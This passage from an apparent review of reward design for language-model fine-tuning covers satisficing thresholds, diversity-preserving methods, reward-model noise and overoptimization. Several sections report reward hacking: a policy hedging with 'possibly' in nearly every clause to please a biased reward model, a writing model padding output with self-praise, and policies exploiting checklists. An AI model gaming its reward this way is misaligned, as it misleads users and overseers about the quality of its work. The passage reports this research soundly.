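At α = 0 or 0.5, training pushes strongly towards the neglected response B. At α = 0.999, the two acceptable responses earn nearly the same reward, about 1 more than a failure, so the reward is almost pass-or-fail.

Kruszewski and colleagues tested the method on formal mathematics in Lean, a language in which a program can check every proof. They trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek prover on about 10,000 problems and kept 200 for testing. They measured accuracy with pass@1 and coverage with pass@256.

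GRPO without a KL penalty was much more accurate than the original model on one attempt, but the original model was ahead when both had 16 attempts. At α = 0.25, the new method had the highest pass@256 of any method tested and improved considerably on the original model's pass@1. At α of 0.995 or more, it roughly matched the pass@1 of the reinforcement-learning methods, usually with better coverage. No value of α was best for every number of attempts. With α at 0.75 or above, the original model matched or surpassed the trained model when both had many attempts.

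A stronger KL penalty gave some of the same protection. Under GRPO with β = 0.1 and under the new method at α = 0.25, fewer problems became easier, but only three problems that the original model could solve became unsolvable within the sampling budget.

Kruszewski and colleagues also measured the variety of the proofs directly. For each problem, they calculated the entropy of the proof commands and of the earlier results used across 256 proof attempts. Models with more varied proofs tended to have a higher pass@256 and a lower pass@1. On one problem they examined closely, GRPO produced 16 identical proofs.

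The method handles a judge's mistakes better than MARA does, because a garbled response that wrongly passes was rare under π_ref and remains rare in the filtered model. For the same reason, the method can't correct a narrow π_ref. Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge that small α makes training unstable without the cap, and that their evidence comes mainly from one task and one base model.

### Preference pairs that favour unusual answers

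Developers can also use a threshold when choosing training examples. DPO usually pairs the highest-scoring response to a prompt with the lowest-scoring one. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead pairs an unusual good response with a typical bad one.

DivPO samples a pool of responses, scores them and marks off a band at each end of the range of scores. If the scores run from 2 to 12 and each band covers 30% of the range, responses scoring 9 or more count as good and those scoring 5 or less count as bad. DivPO pairs the most unusual good response, as the preferred one, with the most typical bad response, as the rejected one. It can measure unusualness by the response's probability under the model, by the rarity of its words or by another language model's rating. Standard DPO then trains the model on these pairs. Because the threshold depends on the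 pool, the method always labels some responses good, even if all of them are poor.

One experiment used a true pass-or-fail reward on an open-ended request. Lanchantin and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. Any output in the correct format earned 1. They sampled 10,000 outputs and divided the number of different values by the number of valid outputs, averaging over the three attributes:

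| Training | Different values | Valid outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 24.1% | 45.5% |
| DPO on newly sampled responses | 8.5% | 99.99% |
| DivPO on newly sampled responses | 54.1% | 99.8% |

The original model chose the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. Ordinary DPO corrected the format but reduced the variety. Part of the fall to 8.5% reflects the larger number of valid outputs, since the share of new values declines as a sample grows. But the percentages imply that the number of different cities also fell, from about 630 with the original model to about 320 after DPO, even though DPO produced more than twice as many valid outputs. DivPO produced about 4,500 different cities. Its average score from the ArmoRM reward model was 0.141, compared with 0.139 for DPO.

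All valid outputs had the same reward here, so Lanchantin and colleagues drew both sides of each DivPO pair from the valid pool. Those pairs taught the model only to prefer unusual values, so the researchers added pairs of valid and invalid outputs to teach it the format. The large gain in variety therefore came from the explicit preference for unusual values, not from the equal rewards.

In a less structured task, the model had to list five words for a story with a given title. With bands covering 30% of the score range, DivPO produced 74.6% more variety than DPO, measured by the number of different words, but its ArmoRM score was 6.4% lower. Compared with the original model, it improved variety by 13.6% and score by 39.6%. With narrower bands, the loss in quality and the gain in variety were both smaller.

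The advantage was smaller in full stories. Lanchantin and colleagues had the original Llama model write a one-paragraph story from each list of words. Stories from DivPO's lists used 15% more different words than those from DPO's lists, and their ArmoRM score was about 2% lower. With bands covering 10% of the range, the gain was only 4%. The experiment shows that varied prompts can produce more varied stories, but because DivPO did not train the model that wrote them, it does not show that DivPO makes a model's own stories more varied.

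### A diversity requirement for the whole batch

The methods so far encourage variety one response at a time. A user who wants several options could instead ask for a set whose items are all good enough and sufficiently different from each other. *Traversing the Satisfaction-Diversity Frontier in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (Zhai, Kasa and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to image generators and calls it satisficing, after Simon. Its target is a batch of independent draws from the filtered model, restricted to batches that pass a diversity test.

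Drawing whole batches until one passes would be very slow, because the chance that every image is good enough falls exponentially with the number of images. SatisDive instead steers four images as the generator produces them, without retraining it. At intervals, the program predicts each finished image and scores it. It sets a cut-off slightly below the best score in the batch, pushes images below the cut-off towards higher scores and pushes the images apart. A sigmoid gives pairs of low-scoring images little weight in the diversity measure, so being different doesn't make up for an image's poor quality. Late in the process, the program replaces images that seem unlikely to reach the cut-off with copies of better ones, which then diverge.

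The table shows results for the SANA-1.6B image generator with the ImageReward reward model. Zhai and colleagues set the evaluation threshold at the median score of unsteered images, so half of them pass. FK steering and DAS are existing methods that steer images towards higher rewards.

| Method | Images above the threshold | Score of the worst image in each batch | Visual difference between images |
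|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 50.0% | 0.41 | 0.706 |
| FK steering | 62.5% | 1.06 | 0.254 |
| DAS | 59.9% | 1.10 | 0.016 |
| SatisDive, strict cut-off | 73.5% | 1.29 | 0.591 |
| SatisDive, looser cut-off | 67.4% | 1.13 | 0.658 |

SatisDive kept most of the original variety and raised the worst scores. Its advantage in quality was less clear in other tests. Under a second reward model, the strict version scored 7.74, above the unsteered images' 7.53 but below FK steering's 7.98. On FLUX.1-dev, another generator, 55.2% of SatisDive's images passed, compared with 61.2% of DAS's, but DAS's images were again nearly identical. At equal visual diversity, SatisDive's worst images scored up to 0.70 points higher than FK steering's on SANA and up to 0.43 higher on FLUX, where the reward model used a different scale.

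Zhai and colleagues also tested a cap alone, limiting DAS's reward at the threshold and leaving its other settings unchanged. Visual diversity rose only from 0.016 to 0.066, compared with 0.706 for unsteered images, and the share of images that passed did not change significantly. This is direct evidence that a cap alone can fail to restore variety. The result may not carry over to language models trained with policy gradients, because reward steering repeatedly replaces lower-scoring candidates with copies of higher-scoring ones. A cap stops that preference only among candidates that have already reached the threshold, and by then the batch may consist of copies of one image.

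## Whether differences above the threshold matter, and the quality lost by ignoring them

Ignoring score differences above a threshold loses nothing if those differences are only noise or taste. If they reflect real quality, training with a threshold does not reward the policy for giving an excellent response instead of an adequate one. A noisy reward model gives different scores to responses that everyone would find equally good. With taste, people do have favourites, but these vary from person to person, so an average score doesn't show them.

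### Equal quality, unequal scores

Viswanathan and colleagues make the case that much of the difference is noise. They propose two measures of a reward model, both with a tolerance ε, so that a score gap no larger than ε counts as a tie:

- *Discriminative ability* is the probability that the model scores the better of two unequal responses more than ε higher.
- *Specificity* is the probability that the model scores two equally good responses within ε of each other. Oversensitivity is one minus specificity.

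A reward model can have perfect discriminative ability and no specificity. Suppose quality comes in whole levels, each level adds s points to the score, and each score has an error between −s/2 and s/2. The errors are too small to reverse the order of responses at different levels, so discriminative ability is 100% at ε = 0. But two equally good responses almost never get exactly the same score, so specificity is 0%. With a larger ε, more ties are recognised but more real differences are missed. If the errors are spread evenly over their range, the average of the two measures for neighbouring levels is at most 83%. With only two quality levels, a cut-off halfway between them gives 100% on both measures.

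Viswanathan and colleagues also analyse normally distributed errors, which can be large enough to reverse the order of two responses. If the two levels are two standard deviations apart, raw scores rank the better response higher 92% of the time and lower 8% of the time. With the halfway cut-off, the order is right 71% of the time and wrong 2.5% of the time, and the rest are ties. The cut-off turns most of the wrong rankings into ties, but also many of the right ones.

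But these proofs can't test the premise of satisficing, because they assume that quality comes in a limited number of levels and that differences in quality within a level don't matter.

### Grouping scores by their uncertainty

A developer doesn't know where the levels lie, so Viswanathan and colleagues estimate them from the reward model's own uncertainty. They score each response four times, each time with a random 2% of the network's units switched off, a technique called *dropout*. The spread of the four scores roughly estimates the model's uncertainty. For each pair of responses to a prompt, they calculate the probability that the two scores differ by less than a set amount Δ. They group the responses into clusters in which this probability is high for every pair. The clusters earn whole-number rewards in order of their average scores.

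For Skywork V1, they chose Δ = 10 and a minimum probability of 80%, using 13 handwritten prompts. If the dropout uncertainty is small, the method splits the Wimbledon scores quoted earlier into an upper cluster of Djokovic, Strýcová and Hsieh, and a lower cluster of Cabal, Farah and Jack Sock, the one wrong answer. Clustering removes the false ranking within each group, but it still gives two correct answers the same reward as a wrong one.

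They tested the method on the 102 prompts with several correct answers in RewardBench 2. They rescaled each prompt's scores and counted gaps within 10% of the spread as ties. Each cell gives discriminative ability and then specificity, in per cent:

| Reward model | Raw scores | Extreme scores clipped | Cut-off at the median | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 / 42.4 | 99.0 / 44.2 | 67.6 / 60.4 | 97.4 / 52.5 |
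| Skywork V2 | 98.1 / 45.2 | 98.0 / 43.4 | 67.3 / 60.1 | 96.0 / 50.4 |
| GRM | 97.0 / 41.4 | 92.9 / 33.9 | 66.5 / 59.4 | 82.6 / 78.5 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3 / 35.4 | 93.0 / 33.1 | 65.7 / 58.7 | 85.4 / 56.0 |

The raw scores separated right from wrong answers very well but treated fewer than half of the equal pairs as ties. Clustering improved the average of the two measures for all four reward models. For Skywork V1, it raised the share of ties recognised by 10 points and lowered discriminative ability by about 2 points.

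There are two reasons to discount these gains a little. The test treats all wrong answers to a prompt as equally bad, so a reward model loses specificity when it scores a near miss above nonsense. Some of the measured oversensitivity may therefore be reasonable partial credit for responses below the threshold. The gain for Skywork V1 is also uncertain. An appendix table gives 98.2% and 43.6% for the same method at its default number of dropout samples, which would be almost no improvement in specificity over the raw scores.

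### Training a policy to hedge

Oversensitivity matters most if a policy exploits it. Viswanathan and colleagues created such a case by training a reward model that mostly rewarded following instructions but also slightly rewarded hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe". They sampled responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and sorted them by whether they followed the instructions and whether they hedged. Most of the training pairs matched a correct response with an incorrect one in the same style. The rest matched a hedged response with an equally correct unhedged one, with the hedged one marked as better. These spurious pairs made up 10% of one training dataset and 20% of another.

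With 20% spurious pairs, the policy trained on raw scores first became better at following instructions and then worse, as its hedging increased. It eventually put "possibly" into nearly every clause of its answer to a riddle. The decline was milder with 10% spurious pairs. Training on clusters kept the policy's accuracy up in both cases and limited the hedging.

Clipping the extreme scores worked well with 10% spurious pairs but very badly with 20%. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that when the spurious reward is strong, clipping removes more of the reward for following instructions than of the reward for hedging, but they did not test this explanation. Whatever the cause, a developer who had tried clipping only on the milder dataset would have missed the failure.

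In the casino example, the policy trained on clusters gave exactly the same answer at step 112 as at step 64. Viswanathan and colleagues present this as convergence on a sensible response. It could equally be a sign of lost diversity, but one prompt isn't enough to tell, and they did not measure diversity.

### Does clustering ever make the policy worse?

The more realistic test used the four existing reward models. Viswanathan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on 60,000 prompts, half of them from real chats and half from mathematics and instruction-following datasets. The reward came only from the reward model, even where a program could have checked the answer. They ran each setting three times. These are the scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, on which the untrained model scored 47.2%:

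| Reward model | Raw, β = 0.01 | Clusters, β = 0.01 | Raw, β = 0.05 | Clusters, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0 ± 1.3 | 49.6 ± 0.5 | 51.9 ± 0.3 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1 ± 1.6 | 47.8 ± 1.5 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 33.4 ± 28.3 |
| GRM | 39.5 ± 0.9 | 45.9 ± 1.4 | 48.5 ± 0.3 | 49.0 ± 0.5 |
| ArmoRM | 19.1 ± 27.0 | 38.0 ± 2.3 | 20.8 ± 16.8 | 45.1 ± 1.5 |

Across MATH and two other benchmarks, the paper reports 10 significant improvements in 24 comparisons and no significant regressions, but the absence of regressions depends on a generous definition. With Skywork V2 at β = 0.05, the average fell from 51.6% to 33.4%, which doesn't count as a regression because the three runs varied so widely that the ranges overlap. The printed figures are consistent with two runs at about 50% and one at about 1%. According to a footnote, the policy in one run answered the worked examples in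 the prompt instead of the question.

According to the footnote, the same failure also affected training on raw scores, and ArmoRM's raw results look similar. Three runs per setting are too few to tell which reward causes it more often. Clustering had a higher average in six of the eight MATH comparisons. The two in which its average was lower both used Skywork V2, the reward model whose specificity clustering had improved least.

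Most of the benefit came from preventing training from making the model worse. The largest gains were with GRM and ArmoRM, where training on raw scores had often done so. Trained policies beat the untrained model in five of the eight settings with raw scores, but only four of the eight with clustered scores. All three benchmarks have checkable answers, so they provide little evidence about the difference between a good story and an excellent one.

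### How people rate alternative good answers

For open-ended prompts, the most direct evidence comes from asking many people to judge the same responses. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 15 responses to each of 50 open-ended requests from real users. Twenty-five people rated each response from 1 to 5. For each request, 25 people also compared ten pairs of responses and could say how strongly they preferred one. The ratings and comparisons total 31,250 judgements.

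People often disagreed about which response was better. For some pairs, they split almost evenly among all the possible verdicts. Jiang and colleagues note that responses preferred by different people often had similar average ratings. Schaeffer and colleagues later challenged three of the paper's central results about how alike language models' outputs are, but these did not include the human ratings.

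Such averages need a lot of data. If different people's ratings of one response have a standard deviation of about 1 point, the difference between two averages of 25 independent ratings has a standard error of about 0.28 points. With three ratings per response, which Jiang and colleagues describe as typical of existing datasets, the standard error is about 0.82. The average ratings of two good responses would then need to differ by about 1.6 points on the five-point scale before anyone could be confident that one was better. A reward model can pool information across many prompts, but the comparisons for a single prompt are rarely enough to rank its best responses.

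Jiang and colleagues then compared the average human ratings with scores from 56 language models, six leading reward models and four language-model judges. Agreement was clearly weaker among responses of similar quality and among those that divided the raters. They conclude that reward models don't give equally good responses equal scores.

Part of this drop occurs because a correlation falls whenever the range of quality narrows. If a score has a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, the correlation would be about 0.28 among responses whose quality varies half as much, even if the model's errors were no larger. The result therefore supports the practical point that noise makes up more of the difference between two scores within a narrow range of quality, but it doesn't show that reward models are worse judges of good responses than of bad ones.

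However, disagreement between people reflects differences in taste as well as noise. Suppose half the users rate response A at 5 and response B at 3, and the other half do the opposite. Both responses average 4, so always giving A is as good on average as choosing between them at random. Variety helps when someone asks again. After two tries, 75% of users have seen their favourite if the policy chooses at random each time, compared with 50% if it always gives A. A policy that knew each user's taste would average 5 on the first try. A threshold on the average rating keeps both responses in use but discards the information about who prefers which.

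### Why the best responses might matter most

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chasing the Tail* that the outcome of training depends mainly on whether the reward correctly ranks the very best responses, which is almost the opposite of the satisficing premise.

They define a response's true quality, between 0 and 1, as the share of the reference policy's responses that it beats, so a policy's average quality is its win rate against π_ref. The reward model assigns the same set of values but may assign them to the wrong responses. At the optimum, a response that the reward model places at percentile v gets a weight proportional to exp(v/β). At β = 0.1, about 63% of the policy's probability goes to the tenth of responses that the reward model ranks highest, so a mistake among those responses affects the policy's average quality far more than a mistake lower down.

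Zhang and colleagues calculated win rates for rewards that rank responses correctly except in one region, where they reverse the order. When the reversal is at the top, the win rate shows no problem while the policy is close to π_ref, but it falls as the KL divergence grows. If the reward ranks only the top 10% of responses correctly, the win rate still approaches the best possible at moderate divergence.

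But a threshold ties the best responses and doesn't reverse them. The same percentile model gives the cost of a tie. A strict pass-or-fail reward for the top 10% leads, as β approaches zero, to the filtered model, whose KL divergence from π_ref is log 10, or about 2.3. The table compares it at that divergence with graded rewards that rank the other 90% correctly:

| How the reward orders the best tenth | Win rate against π_ref |
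|---|---|
| Correctly | 96.3% |
| As a tie (pass-or-fail) | 95.0% |
| At random | 94.4% |
| In reverse | 92.5% |

On these assumptions, ignoring differences at the top loses 1.3 points if the reward model ranks the best responses perfectly and gains 0.6 if it ranks them at random. The two camps therefore disagree largely about how well reward models can rank good responses, which can't be determined from theory.

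Win rates also don't measure how much better the best responses are. Moving from the 95th to the 99.9th percentile adds only about 5 points to a win rate, whether the improvement is a better adjective or a line that readers remember for years. Someone who needs one outstanding slogan could lose much more from a threshold than the table suggests.

### Breaking ties between great answers

Zhang and colleagues tested whether finer distinctions among strong responses help in practice. Their reward was a weighted checklist. GPT-4.1 wrote a first checklist for each prompt, then examined pairs of strong responses and added criteria that distinguished them. "Good" pairs came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, "great" pairs from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the most varied set from several strong models. The researchers then used GRPO to train the 8-billion-parameter base model Qwen3-8B-Base, and GPT-4.1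 compared its responses with those of Qwen3-8B, a more capable version of the same model.

| Checklist | Win rate, general prompts | Win rate, medical prompts | HealthBench score | Accuracy on stronger pairs | Accuracy on weaker pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 31.3% | 21.7% | 0.300 | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| After one good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 0.291 | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| After one great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 0.316 | 45.8% | 66.7% |
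| After four great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 0.335 | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| After four great, varied pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 0.351 | 47.9% | 69.8% |

The last two columns show how often the checklist agreed with GPT-4.1 about which of two responses was better. Ties counted as mistakes, which is one reason accuracy on the stronger pairs could fall below 50%. Like a threshold, a checklist can easily give two strong responses the same score. Adding criteria that broke such ties improved the trained policy, most of all on medical prompts.

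This is the best evidence that differences among good responses can matter, but the experiment doesn't isolate their effect. The final checklist was also more accurate on weaker pairs, and the checklist with the highest accuracy on stronger pairs did not produce the best policy. GPT-4.1 both wrote the checklists and judged the results, so the win rates may partly reflect its preferences. Zhang and colleagues used the same model for both to rule out a mismatch between the training signal and the judge. The rise on HealthBench, which uses criteria from medical experts, suggests that at least some of the improvement was real.

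One of their examples shows what a threshold could miss. Two great answers about a patient with serious symptoms got the same score under the first checklist. An added criterion required the answer to call for urgent imaging, such as a CT scan, and only one of them did, which is not a difference of noise or taste. A defender of satisficing could reply that an answer without urgent imaging was never acceptable, so the standard was too low. But the developer would then have to find every such requirement before setting the threshold.

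### Creative writing

Excellent and acceptable work may differ most in creative writing, but the evidence is indirect. Liao and colleagues trained their writing reward model on 200,000 examples in which people chose the better of two pieces, judging quality, style and other features. Training a language model on the reward model's graded score improved its writing, whereas training on a pass-or-fail check of constraints made it worse. The graded score therefore contained useful information that the constraint check lacked. Liao and colleagues did not test the same score capped at a good level, which would have shown how much differences above that level matter.

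Graded scores for writing can also reward needless explanation and self-praise. *Writing-Zero* (2025) compared two versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, one trained with GRPO and an ordinary reward model, the other with a different algorithm and a reward model that compares pieces in pairs. Responses averaged 1,872 in length for the first version and 1,292 for the second. Needless explanation or self-praise after the piece averaged 417 for the first and 58 for the second. Because the reward and the algorithm both changed, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the graded score, but it shows that a policy can earn a high writing score partly by praising its own work.

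### When a lower score means better responses

Training on a flattened reward usually leads to a lower raw reward-model score than training on the raw score. The lower score would mean lower quality only if the extra points reflected quality.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, showed how a proxy reward can diverge from the quality it is meant to measure. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained proxy reward models on its preferences, and then optimised against the proxies. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold score first rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence and later declines.

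For reinforcement learning, the fitted curve has the form

gold score gain = d × (a − b log d),

where d is the square root of KL(π, π_ref), and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The gain is largest when log d = a/b − 1. Relative to that peak, the formula gives:

| KL divergence relative to the peak | Share of the largest gain |
|---|---|
| One quarter | 85% |
| Equal | 100% |
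| Four times | 61% |
| 7.4 times | 0% |

Stopping early therefore loses less quality than going too far by the same factor. This supports a saturating reward, as long as it actually keeps the policy closer to π_ref. A policy at four times the peak divergence could have a much higher proxy score than one at a quarter of it and still give worse responses.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar curve for methods such as DPO, using GPT-4 to judge quality. The formula fitted about twice as well as a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted almost as well as the formula, so the exact percentages in the table are less certain than the curve's rise and fall.

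A developer still can't calculate the peak in advance. Gao and colleagues found a clean pattern in how the constants change with reward model size, but not with the amount of preference data. Checking whether flattening the reward has lowered quality therefore requires people or a judge that wasn't used in training. The training reward isn't enough, since in the chat results MARA scored slightly lower than RLOO on it but higher on the held-out reward.

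### Four kinds of loss

When an independent judge does find lower quality, there are several possible causes, and each calls for a different remedy.

Ignoring differences above the threshold can lower the best quality a policy reaches, because the reward no longer favours excellent responses over adequate ones, even when the policy could find them. More training doesn't help. The evidence on this is thin. Fu and colleagues found similar peak win rates for flattened and raw rewards, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues' damping ablation suggested a small, noisy fall in helpfulness. Both used smooth curves. Zhang and colleagues showed that adding distinctions can raise quality, but did not measure how much quality falls when distinctions are removed from a good reward. None of these studies ran the direct test, which would cap one graded reward at several levels and ask readers to compare the resulting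 policies at equal KL divergence.

Ignoring differences above the threshold can slow learning, so the policy needs more training to reach the same quality. Razin and colleagues measured this with a compressed but perfectly accurate reward. Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge that discrete rewards might limit a model's peak ability by slowing learning. Clustering also lengthened their runs by about 15%, because the reward model had to score each response several times.

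A misplaced threshold can erase the difference in reward between correct and wrong answers. On RewardBench 2, Skywork V1's raw scores put every correct answer above every wrong one on 99.0% of prompts. Cutting the scores off at the median reduced this to 2.9%. The reward model was the same, but a median cut-off passes about half of the answers however many are correct. If a prompt has two correct answers and six wrong ones, at least two wrong ones pass.

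A threshold that is too low also loses more quality than a strict one. In the percentile model above, passing the top half of responses gives a win rate of 75%, while a perfectly graded reward reaches about 81.5% at the same KL divergence. Passing only the top tenth cuts that gap from 6.5 points to 1.3. But a higher threshold makes successes rarer early in training, which can slow learning.

The policy may exploit the remaining signal by reaching the threshold without a correct answer. Suppose a correct answer earns 2 points and hedging earns 0.5. With a threshold of 2, hedging alone fails, and adding it to a correct answer gains nothing. But if the reward model gives 2 points for hedging, a wrong but hedged answer passes and earns the full reward. Clipping collapsed in the hedging experiment, which shows that limiting extreme scores can fail in this way when the spurious reward is strong,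 although that experiment did not use a pass mark.

Zhang and colleagues measured how models exploited checklists in longer runs on medical and financial prompts. With the first checklist, or one refined on a single pair, win rates and benchmark scores peaked early and then fell quickly. With the checklist refined on four varied pairs of great responses, they declined much later. Coarser rewards were therefore easier to exploit here, whereas Viswanathan and colleagues found the opposite when they clustered scores. The results probably differ because clustering mostly removed distinctions between equally good responses, while refining the checklist added criteria that a response could not meet through style alone.
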